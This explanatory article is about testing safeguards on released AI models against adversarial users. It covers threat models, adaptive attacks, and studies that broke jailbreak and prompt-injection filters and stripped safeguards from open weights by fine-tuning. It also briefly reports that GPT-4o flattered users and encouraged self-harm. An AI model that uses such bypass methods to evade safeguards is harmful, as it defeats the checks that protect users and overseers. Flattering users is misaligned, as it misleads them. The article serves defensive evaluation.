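# Testing and designing mechanisms that limit the unintended use of released AI models when some users are adversarial

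## Released models, adversarial users and threat models

A released model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that people outside the organisation providing it can use. Some providers offer a hosted model, which stays on their own servers while users send it inputs and receive its outputs. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Weights that anyone can download, run and modify are called open weights. Unintended use is any use the provider does not permit. It may be harmful, such as getting help with a cyberattack, or merely unlicensed, such as building a product on a model whose licence forbids it. It also includes passing off generated text as a person's own work, if the provider wants its outputs to stay recognisable as AI-generated.

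Providers try to limit or trace unintended use by hiding signals in outputs, restricting accounts, training models to refuse, and locking models so that they work badly without a secret. Most users never try to defeat these mechanisms, but a few work hard at it. A trial on a sample of everyday traffic measures how well a mechanism works when nobody is trying to get around it. To test it against adversarial users, a tester first has to write what security researchers call a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they can access and what resources they have.

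### Forms of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes release as a spectrum, from models that a company keeps for its own use to models whose weights, data and code are available to anyone without restriction. Designers of mechanisms to limit unintended use mainly need to know what the provider can still see, change or revoke at each point on this spectrum.

The provider of a hosted model can do all of these because every request passes through its servers. Requests usually arrive through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), an early overview of release options, noted that hosting lets the provider track users, watch for risky activity and limit the rate of requests. The provider can also repair or withdraw the model. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in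 April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) use this episode in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show what a hosting provider can do after a mistake.

The company that hosts a model need not be the one that developed it. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists third parties that offered API access to Meta's Llama 3.1. For DeepSeek v3, it lists both third parties and the developer. When a third party hosts a developer's open weights, it sees its customers' traffic but the developer does not.

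Some hosts also let users fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The user changes the model's behaviour without holding its weights, and the provider can inspect and filter the examples because it runs the training. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) described this oversight as a main difference from fine-tuning at home. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data to fine-tune its gpt-3.5-turbo model. The oversight is imperfect, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an open technical problem for fine-tuning services.

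*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes gated download as access for identified people, who may download parts of a model such as its weights. The provider knows who received a copy and can refuse later applicants. It does not see what recipients do with the file, and if one of them passes it on, the provider loses most of its control over who has access. Providers sometimes release a model to a small group first, then widen access as they learn how people use it.

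When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it no longer has even a list of recipients. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), people generally call a release "open-source" once anyone can download the weights, although the developer may still withhold the training data or code. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are examples. A licence may restrict use, as the one for the BLOOM model does, but it places only a legal limit on what users do, not a technical one. A provider can ship a content filter with the weights, but the user can leave it off. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every existing copy would still work. Ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models,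 but this hinders honest users as much as adversarial ones.

### Four families of mechanism

An output watermark is a hidden signal in what a model produces, for instance in its choice of words or in the pixels of an image. A detector, which usually needs a secret key, checks whether a piece of content carries the signal. The user still gets the full essay or picture, and the watermark only lets somebody trace it to the model afterwards. Its usefulness also depends on how the model is released. Some watermarks adjust how the model picks each word during generation and leave the weights unchanged, and Casper and colleagues point out that users who run the model themselves can disable this step.

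Access controls are rules a provider enforces about who may use which capabilities of a hosted model, and how much. They include identity checks and caps on requests, and providers commonly combine them with filters that screen inputs and outputs. They prevent unintended use, and the account records behind them also help trace it. They require a provider between the user and the model. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of large language models (LLMs), Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) call moderation, monitoring and access controls inapplicable once the weights are open.

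Safeguards built into a model's weights are distributed with every copy of the model. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge, or filter the training data so that it never learns that knowledge. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and they are among the few available for open-weight models. But anyone who has the weights can modify them. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate modification. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, developers can only aim to make removing them laborious.

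Ownership marks and usage keys protect the provider's claim to the model itself. An ownership mark is a hidden property of the weights, such as an unusual response to certain inputs or a faint statistical pattern in the parameters, that lets the provider recognise a copy. It can help trace unlicensed use but doesn't prevent it. A usage key is a secret that a locked model needs to perform well, and it is meant to prevent anyone without it from using the model. A related idea, hardware locking, ties a model to certified secure hardware. Casper and colleagues think this could at best help in niche applications, because few developers and users have the equipment.

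### Ordinary use, accidental change and attack

People say that a mechanism "works" in several senses, and tests often establish only the easiest one. Reliability in ordinary use means that the mechanism does its job on what everyday users send and receive. For example, a watermark detector finds the watermark in an unedited essay and doesn't flag human-written essays. Robustness to accidental change means that the mechanism still works after alterations not meant as attacks, such as when a news site compresses a watermarked photograph, or when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless customer letters, which can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Security means that the mechanism still works when an opponent is trying to make it fail.

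*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that model how an environment behaves, states that evidence against random corruption cannot replace evidence against an adaptive adversary, who designs an attack around the particular mechanism. For example, an image watermark that survives every common compression setting may still fail against an edit chosen to remove it.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safeguard shouldn't be dismissed altogether just because attackers can get past it. Refusal training and content filters reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get around a model's refusals) defeat them. The paper compares this with image recognition, where earlier research found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common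 distortions. It recommends judging safeguards separately against accidents and against attacks. It also acknowledges that some users are hard to place in either category, such as people who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement, as some did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

### Average case and worst case

Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish two questions about open-weight models. The average-case question is whether an average user will accidentally remove the safeguards and so risk deploying a less safe model. The worst-case question is whether the developer can prevent *any* adversary from removing them. They note that most stakeholders care about both, but that the worst-case question matters more where misuse could do critical harm, because failing to stop the adversary then amounts to failing to prevent the harm.

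A filter's success rate can be very different for random requests and for an attacker who knows what gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers write 1,000 differently worded requests for help with fraud, and a hosted model's filter stops 990 of them. Someone who picks one of the 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of getting through. But the ten wordings that passed will keep passing, so an attacker who knows one of them will send that one, and the filter's success rate against that attacker will be zero.

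An attacker who knows no wording that gets past the filter can search for one. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or post it for others. If the provider closes each account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of getting past the same filter, while an attacker with thirty accounts has a 95% chance.

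Running more random tests does not show how a system will hold up under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning systems, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary who finds the failing case can cause the failure deliberately. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a failure that ordinary use triggers once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls the trigger.

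The two questions also require different calculations. To estimate an average, a tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand cases and takes the mean. One common definition of worst-case loss in the guide combines a maximum with an average. For each ordinary input, the tester finds the altered version within a permitted distance that does the most damage, then averages that damage over the inputs. For a watermark, this means averaging over texts but assuming the most damaging permitted edit of each one. Testers usually can't search every permitted edit, so they approximate the maximum by attacking as well as they know how. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a better attack may exist even if all the ones they tried failed.

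### The fields of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should be secure and the guarantees it gives under those conditions. It typically rests on assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For released models, it helps to divide capabilities into access and budget, and to state separately what counts as success and whether the attacker or the defender moves last.

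The *goal* is what the attacker wants to achieve. An attacker targeting a watermark may want removal, which means changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark, or forgery, which means making content that the detector wrongly attributes to the marked model. A watermark can do well against one and badly against the other, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless the goal is specified. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, people who build malware detectors worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse.

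The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from black-box, where the attacker starts with no information about the model's internals, to white-box, where the attacker knows the model and its parameters completely. A careful threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the mechanism and the deployed version, since an attacker may know some of these and not others.

*Access* is what the attacker can observe or change. It depends mostly on how the model is released. A hosted model exposes its inputs and outputs, and perhaps a fine-tuning service, while open weights expose everything. A threat model should list access to the watermark detector separately, because a provider that lets the public check whether a text carries its watermark also lets attackers check whether they have removed it.

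The attacker's *budget* covers queries, computation, data, money and expert time. In work on altered images, it is often a limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel. Such limits make robustness computable in principle, but they suit some fields badly. Carlini and colleagues note that for malware, the size of the change doesn't matter as long as the program still does its damage.

The *success condition* should require that the attack's output still be useful to the attacker. Removing the watermark from an essay does not count as success if it also destroys the essay's meaning. The condition should also state how often the attack has to work, whether once or nine times in ten. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that researchers report success at the deepest level they have demonstrated, so that a change inside a model is not mistaken for a harmful action, or a harmful action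 for actual harm.

*Who moves last* is the easiest field to leave implicit in a written threat model. The host of a model can watch an attack, change the filter and wait for the next attempt. A provider that releases open weights makes its last move when it uploads them, and attackers can keep working after that. Watermarks on hosted models are an intermediate case because the provider can change the mark in future outputs but not in text it has already released. The order matters for testing because, by the survey's rule, a study of one fixed alteration against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can try again.

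### One watermark, two opponents

Take a provider that watermarks the text from its hosted model and consider the same watermark twice. The entries below are illustrative.

| Field | A student with a rewriting tool | A funded disinformation group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Removal from one essay | Removal from thousands of posts, and perhaps forgery, to make a genuine statement look machine-written |
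| Knowledge | Has heard that a watermark may exist | Knows the published method, everything except the key |
| Access | The ordinary chat page; no detector | Many accounts, outputs in bulk, the detector if it is public, other models |
| Budget | An evening and a cheap tool | Skilled staff, months, paid computation |
| Success condition | The detector misses the essay and the essay still earns a pass | Most posts escape and read naturally; for forgery, one convincing fake may be enough |
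| Who moves last | The school, which runs the detector after the essay is in | The group, which adjusts after each failure |

A test for the first column is fairly simple. Testers put several hundred marked essays through the common rewriting tools, check that the results still read well, and count how many the detector flags. They must also measure how often it flags essays that students wrote themselves. Both opponents are adversaries, but the student is a weak one who makes a single attempt without feedback.

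The figure from that test has little bearing on the second column, because the group can collect outputs and try to infer the secret rule behind the watermark, or keep rewriting text until a public detector reports nothing. To estimate the group's chances, a provider needs testers who know the design and have time to work against it, as well as a separate test of forgery. Filling in the access row also shows that the group can generate its posts with an open-weight model and disable any watermark that depends on the generation step. No test of the watermark will measure this option. A watermark on the hosted model may do very little against an opponent who has it, even if nobody ever removes the watermark.

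### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the second column, the group is assumed to know the method fully. Security engineers routinely make this assumption, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule was that a system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The modern form, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that only the key should need to stay secret. Engineers follow it because designs leak through staff, captured equipment and the inspection of software, and replacing a design is much harder than issuing a new key.

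Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm can stay secret, even when the attacker cannot see inside the model. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the output returned to recover the vector. Randomness that the system draws afresh for each query from a known distribution is acceptable.

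The conditions affect the four families differently. A provider can replace a watermark key for future outputs, but each design needs testing to find out whether an attacker with enough marked text can work out the rule. Customers hold the usage keys and may leak them. An open-weight safeguard has no key, and all of it is in the file the attacker has downloaded, so it can only hold up if undoing it takes too much work.

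### A bounded claim: the TL-15 safe

Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest following the example of steel safe makers, who long ago stopped claiming that nobody can open their safes. A safe rated TL-15 under a standard of the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories can withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. According to *Burglary Rating Classification*, a page by the vendor Security Safe Store, the attacker succeeds by opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Only the time with tools on the safe counts towards the 15 minutes.

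The rating specifies most fields of a threat model, so a buyer can see what it leaves out. It covers the door and front of the safe, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can reach the back. Among the stronger ratings, TL-30 doubles the attack time and adds power saws and cutting wheels to the attacker's tools, and a further grade covers all six sides.

Open weights differ from safes in one important respect. A burglar who has opened one TL-15 safe must start again on the next, but an attacker who has stripped the safeguards from a set of weights can upload the result so that nobody else has to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The budget in a threat model for downloadable models should therefore be that of the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result, even if the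 typical user could never carry out the attack.

Some critics distrust bounded claims for the broader reason that a provider who chooses the opponent can choose a weak one and advertise the victory. Published research gives this worry some basis. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they call resisting such attackers a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defence will resist others. They also concede that one of the most popular threat models in their field, in which the attacker may make only tiny changes to an image, is highly limited and a poor match for real threats.

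They still keep that threat model, partly because a defence that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, and partly because others can check the result. Without a threat model, they argue, a security claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an unlimited attacker can defeat any defence. Once a threat model is stated, both defenders and critics have to keep to it. A critic who beats the defence with an attack it never claimed to resist has learned something about its usefulness but has not broken it. Qi and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that a safeguard that only prevents harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals is still progress, provided its makers say which modifications they designed it for and tested it against.

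This only partly answers the objection, because a checkable claim can still be trivial, and no rule of method forces a provider to choose an adversary worth resisting. But the bound helps outsiders notice when a provider has chosen a weak one. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguard survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The announcement could be accurate, but anyone who can convert steps into money can see that the safeguard is a small obstacle. They could not make that conversion if the developer had written only "tamper-resistant".

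## Adaptive attacks and the other ways of testing

Once a provider has written a threat model, testers can attack the mechanism under the conditions it describes. They usually start with published attacks, but a mechanism that resists all of these may still be insecure. Researchers have often broken such mechanisms with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular mechanism being tested.

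### From "the known attacks failed" to "the mechanism is secure"

The inference needs at least four further premises:

1. The testers ran the attacks correctly.
2. The attacks failed because the mechanism has no such weakness, and not because it happens to interfere with those particular attacks.
3. Real attackers will not spend more than the testers did.
4. Nobody will devise a better attack while the mechanism is in use.

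Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. A designer who hopes the attack will fail has little reason to look for such a mistake.

Interference is common because every published attack comes with settings that its inventors tuned on older defences. A new defence may stop those settings from working without fixing the underlying weakness. An attacker who understands the defence can then change the settings or the attack itself.

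A test with a fixed budget doesn't show what an attacker could do by exceeding that budget. The assumption that nobody will find a better attack is a prediction. If it turns out to be wrong, the provider of a hosted model can respond, but for open weights the prediction has to hold for as long as copies circulate.

A defender who claims security must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker can refute the claim with one successful attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

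Failed attacks are evidence that a mechanism is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. As an invented example, suppose 80% of new mechanisms of some kind have a serious weakness, and that a thorough test finds such a weakness 90% of the time while a superficial test finds it 10% of the time. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism is weak drops from 80% to about 29%. If the superficial test finds nothing, it drops only to about 78%. In practice, nobody knows how often a given test finds existing weaknesses, and the best available guide is the track record of earlier tests.

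### Defences against adversarial examples

The longest such record comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The standard attack uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the image would most increase the model's error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times.

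Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The models still made the same errors, but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient. Some defences inserted a step that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed with each calculation, or chained so many calculations together that the gradient shrank towards zero or became extremely large. The researchers overcame these obstacles by approximating the missing gradient, averaging over the randomness or reformulating the problem. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the six, when used without additional protection,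 to between 0% and 9%.

The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images, and the results of the new attacks were consistent with its designers' claims. Its designers had already run all the tests that the paper recommends for spotting obfuscated gradients. Adaptive testing therefore identified a defence with real but limited strength, as well as breaking others.

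Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, they got past every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but did not drop any after seeing the results.

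Most of the designers had made an honest attempt at adaptive testing. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. In many of the original tests, the attack algorithm also tried to maximise a number that did not reliably indicate that the model would make an error, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The designers of all but one of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one did not reply. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

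### Checks on the strength of an attack

These failures gave testers a set of checks for telling whether a defence is strong or the attack on it was weak. The best known tests whether the attack budget was large enough. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first test used too few steps and overstated the defence's strength. Testers should plot the success rate against the budget and keep raising the budget until the curve levels off.

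A flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck, and several checks help to reveal this. An attack with full access to the model should do better than one that uses only its outputs, and a many-step attack should do better than a single-step one. Random changes should not cause failures that the gradient attack missed. If testers remove every limit on how far they may alter an image, the attack should always succeed, since they could substitute a different picture. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty. Testers can also confirm that a new attack works at all by trying it on an undefended model or on a defence that others have already broken.

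Testers should combine success rates case by case, counting an attack as successful on a case if any of the methods tried works on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the test images and another succeeds on the other half. Their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Using different kinds of attack helps, because near-copies of one method tend to fail on the same cases. Testers should not rely on an attack that the designers used in training, since the model may have learned to resist that attack and little else.

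Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied the budget check to open weights. They took six published defences meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests, and built each into four models. Then they ran the same plain fine-tuning attack for longer, at three training speeds, measuring harmfulness at 21 points during each run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in some runs the attacker got harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability. Apart from its length, the attack was not tailored to any defence, so an adaptive attacker might have done better.

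Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known when they wrote did not satisfy them all.

### The Attacker Moves Second

When attention shifted to language models, many researchers went back to testing defences on fixed collections of known attacks. To show what this practice misses, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested two against jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary, and ten against prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

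Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed some inputs, scored how well each one did, and used the promising ones to propose more. Depending on the version, the proposals came from gradient calculations, a language model trained through reinforcement learning to attack, an evolutionary search that used a language model to vary earlier attempts, or people. For each defence, the team chose the versions they thought most likely to work.

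| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions mark or repeat what the model should trust, or discourage harmful answers | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filters | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
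| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that planted instructions should disturb | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2%.

Tests of MELON, one of the secret checks, provide a rare measurement of how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. MELON, described as a "provable defense" in the title of the paper that introduced it, runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the published method.

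The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Entrants did not know which defences they might face, but they could watch the model's reasoning and actions and try again. Together, they beat every challenge. On a subset of cases used for comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The human result pools the attempts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

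The numbers don't measure how hard each defence is to beat, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power in order to find out whether it can be beaten at all. They used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking one above another. They also consider filters a useful part of a larger system, since filters stop unsophisticated attacks. But the study does show that a defence isn't necessarily secure against new attacks just because old ones almost never succeed.

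Other researchers have found similar results. *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 re-evaluation of a jailbreak defence, describes an attack on Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences, that succeeded every time after only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. A possible exception is a defence that sits outside the model and restricts the actions an AI agent may take. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it was adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The sample size was only three and the results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that a fixed rule about actions is harder to get around than a model's judgement.

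### Why language models are harder to test

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made adversarial ML research harder at every stage. They fear another decade of work with little progress.

The problems are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier either mislabels a picture or doesn't, but people disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful. It is also unclear which attacks should count, because the old limits on changes to each pixel have no counterpart for a jailbreak, which can be any text. Since nobody can stop an attacker from editing open weights, testers have to decide whether an edited model has learned something useful to the attacker, and how much general ability it has lost.

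They are also harder to solve. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it in small, continuous steps along a gradient, and "produce something harmful" is not a quantity that an algorithm can maximise directly. When the paper appeared, people still found stronger attacks than algorithms did. Designers therefore lack an efficient automated attack to train and test against, and a bounded set of attacks about which they could prove anything.

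Test results are less reliable because testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, or the attack may work on the judge as well as on the model being tested. A defence that used the same judge as its filter would automatically get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge counts as harmful. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

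A stronger attack will not expose every flaw of this kind. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what a defence is allowed to read while testers score it. The defence produced a statistically significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. The attack, prompts, defence and judge were held constant. Testers therefore need to confirm that the defence receives only what it would receive in real use.

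Rando and colleagues address several objections. One is that the field has only moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce failures enough in practice. They accept that layered systems have protected users, but point out that complex, secret systems are also hard for outsiders to examine. They add that newer models do seem harder to attack, although this may reflect better average behaviour rather than a better worst case. They advise separating research that demonstrates a real vulnerability, where a loose definition of harm may be good enough, from research that aims at scientific understanding, which needs narrow and precise problems.

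The argument applies more to some mechanisms for released models than to others. A watermark detector gives a definite result, so part of the success condition is as clear as it was for image classifiers, but testers must still judge the quality of the altered text or picture. Refusals and unlearning have both difficulties.

### Six sources of evidence

A provider can draw on several sources of evidence besides its own adaptive attacks.

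| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmarks | How mechanisms compare on the same attacks; whether an update has reopened an old weakness | Resistance to an attack built for the mechanism |
| The designers' own adaptive attacks | Weaknesses that are easiest to see from the inside | That the designers tried as hard to break the mechanism as to build it |
| Independent re-evaluation | Whether a claim survives people with no stake in it | Security, when the re-evaluation finds nothing |
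| Contests and bounties | What many motivated people find, including tricks that no algorithm has produced | What a richer or more patient attacker would find, or anything the rules exclude |
| Records of real use | Which attacks people actually bother with | Attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers who have not yet had a reason to try |
| Proofs | That no attack within stated limits can work | Anything outside those limits |

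Fixed benchmarks are easy to run and repeat. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 defences and plotted how success changed as the attacks grew stronger, which allows a fairer comparison than a single number. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends using both attacks withheld from the designers, to test whether a defence generalises, and new adaptive attacks, to test whether it has merely moved the weakness elsewhere.

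Designers know their mechanism best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But designers are also the people most easily persuaded that it works, and the thirteen defences broken in 2020 show how little a claim to have tested adaptive attacks can guarantee. A reader should look for which attacks the designers tried, what resources those attacks required and why the designers expected them to work.

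Testing by outsiders corrects for the wishful thinking of a defence's designers, but the results still need careful reading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published safeguards with attackers who know each defence, and presents the results as those of a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers. It also reports that one defence could not be attacked adaptively within the available budget. Without this information, a reader might have thought that the defence had withstood an adaptive attack.

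Contests and bounties bring in people a laboratory may not think to hire. Organisers have held contests for image watermarks, and providers have offered bounties for getting past the classifiers on hosted models. The prizes affect what people look for. In the contest by Nasr and colleagues, shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged entrants to keep refining attacks that already worked. If nobody wins a contest, the result means little unless the organisers can say how many skilled people took part and for how long.

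A proof covers every attack within its scope, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but that scope is often small. Carlini and colleagues explain that a typical proof about an image classifier covers only changes below a certain size to a specific set of images, and establishes nothing about images outside that set. Designers also usually have to build the model to suit the proof, and in 2019 the best unproven defences appeared to offer far more protection than proven ones. The attacks that beat MELON exploited a difference between its two runs, which shows why it is important to check what a proof assumes.

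Many fields still rely on the weakest evidence. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to protect images by embedding signals in them, including marks that trace where an image came from. It grades each method by whether its designers tested it against a fixed system, against routine processing such as compression, or against informed opponents who try to remove or forge the signal. Most methods had faced only fixed or weakly adaptive opponents, and little of the evidence came from outside controlled benchmarks.

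### Are real attackers weaker?

Some security practitioners object that few real attackers behave like the adaptive attackers in research papers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports a slogan from joint work between industry and academia: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group of researchers for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to evade intrusion detection. Attackers can't see inside these systems or query them, so simple changes made blind are more practical.

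Public records give the objection some support. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from the case list of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics with no malicious purpose carried out some of them, and others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. If defending against sophisticated attacks makes a product slower or less accurate, a provider may reasonably ask which real attackers the defence would stop.

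But an attacker can adapt without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that someone could make random changes to a file, keep the most promising version and repeat. The entrants in the 2025 contest won every challenge without gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers usually have less access than research attackers and face a whole system, but they don't have to keep their changes invisible as research attackers do.

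The facts about intrusion detection also apply poorly to released models, because anyone with an account can query a hosted chatbot, and anyone who downloads open weights can compute gradients.

The human expertise needed for adaptive attacks is also falling. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In March 2025 Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for defences against adversarial examples and told them to write attacks. One agent broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real implementations, and the best result on the real ones was 21%. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invent new attack algorithms for language models. Against an open-weight safety model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of test requests about chemical, biological, radiological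 and nuclear weapons, while existing algorithms reached 50% at most. The two studies cover different tasks, so they do not form a single trend, and the *Claudini* attacks require access to the weights. Even so, the claim that adaptive attacks need a rare specialist is now hard to defend. The *Claudini* attacks are all public, so others can use them without repeating the research.

The objection is strongest where an attack takes many resources, can't be reused and gains the attacker little. A school worried about AI-written essays may learn more from tests with cheap rewriting tools than from attacks by a laboratory with unlimited computing. The objection is weakest for open-weight models, because one capable person can break a safeguard and share the result. Providers can cover both situations by reporting the results of both simple and adaptive attacks, along with the resources each required.

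### A protocol for an adaptive test

The steps below combine the advice in these papers into one procedure. It applies to any of the four families of mechanism.

1. Write down the threat model before testing, including the budget and what counts as success. Decide in advance what result would make the provider change or withdraw the mechanism.
2. Fix the version under test. Give the testers the design, the code and any access the threat model allows, and withhold only secrets that the provider could replace. Confirm that the mechanism sees no information during the test that it would lack in real use.
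3. Measure ordinary performance first. A filter that blocks everything resists every attack, so record how often the mechanism stops legitimate use and how much it degrades the model.
4. Run the known attacks on the protected model and on an unprotected copy. If an attack fails on the copy too, repair it before drawing any conclusion. Treat the results as a minimum standard.
5. Ask why each known attack failed, and list the ways in which the mechanism might still be weak. Look for a single component whose failure would defeat the whole, and build the simplest attack that targets it.
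6. Check that the score guiding the attack tracks real success. Read a sample of the apparent successes and failures by hand, because an automated judge can be wrong in both directions.
7. Increase the budget until success stops rising, then double it once more. If the money runs out while the curve is still climbing, report that.
8. Try attacks of different kinds, with skilled people among the attackers. Count a case as broken if any permitted attack breaks it.
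9. Bring in people who did not build the mechanism and who gain nothing if it passes. Pay them for successful attacks, and record how many took part, what they knew and how long they spent.
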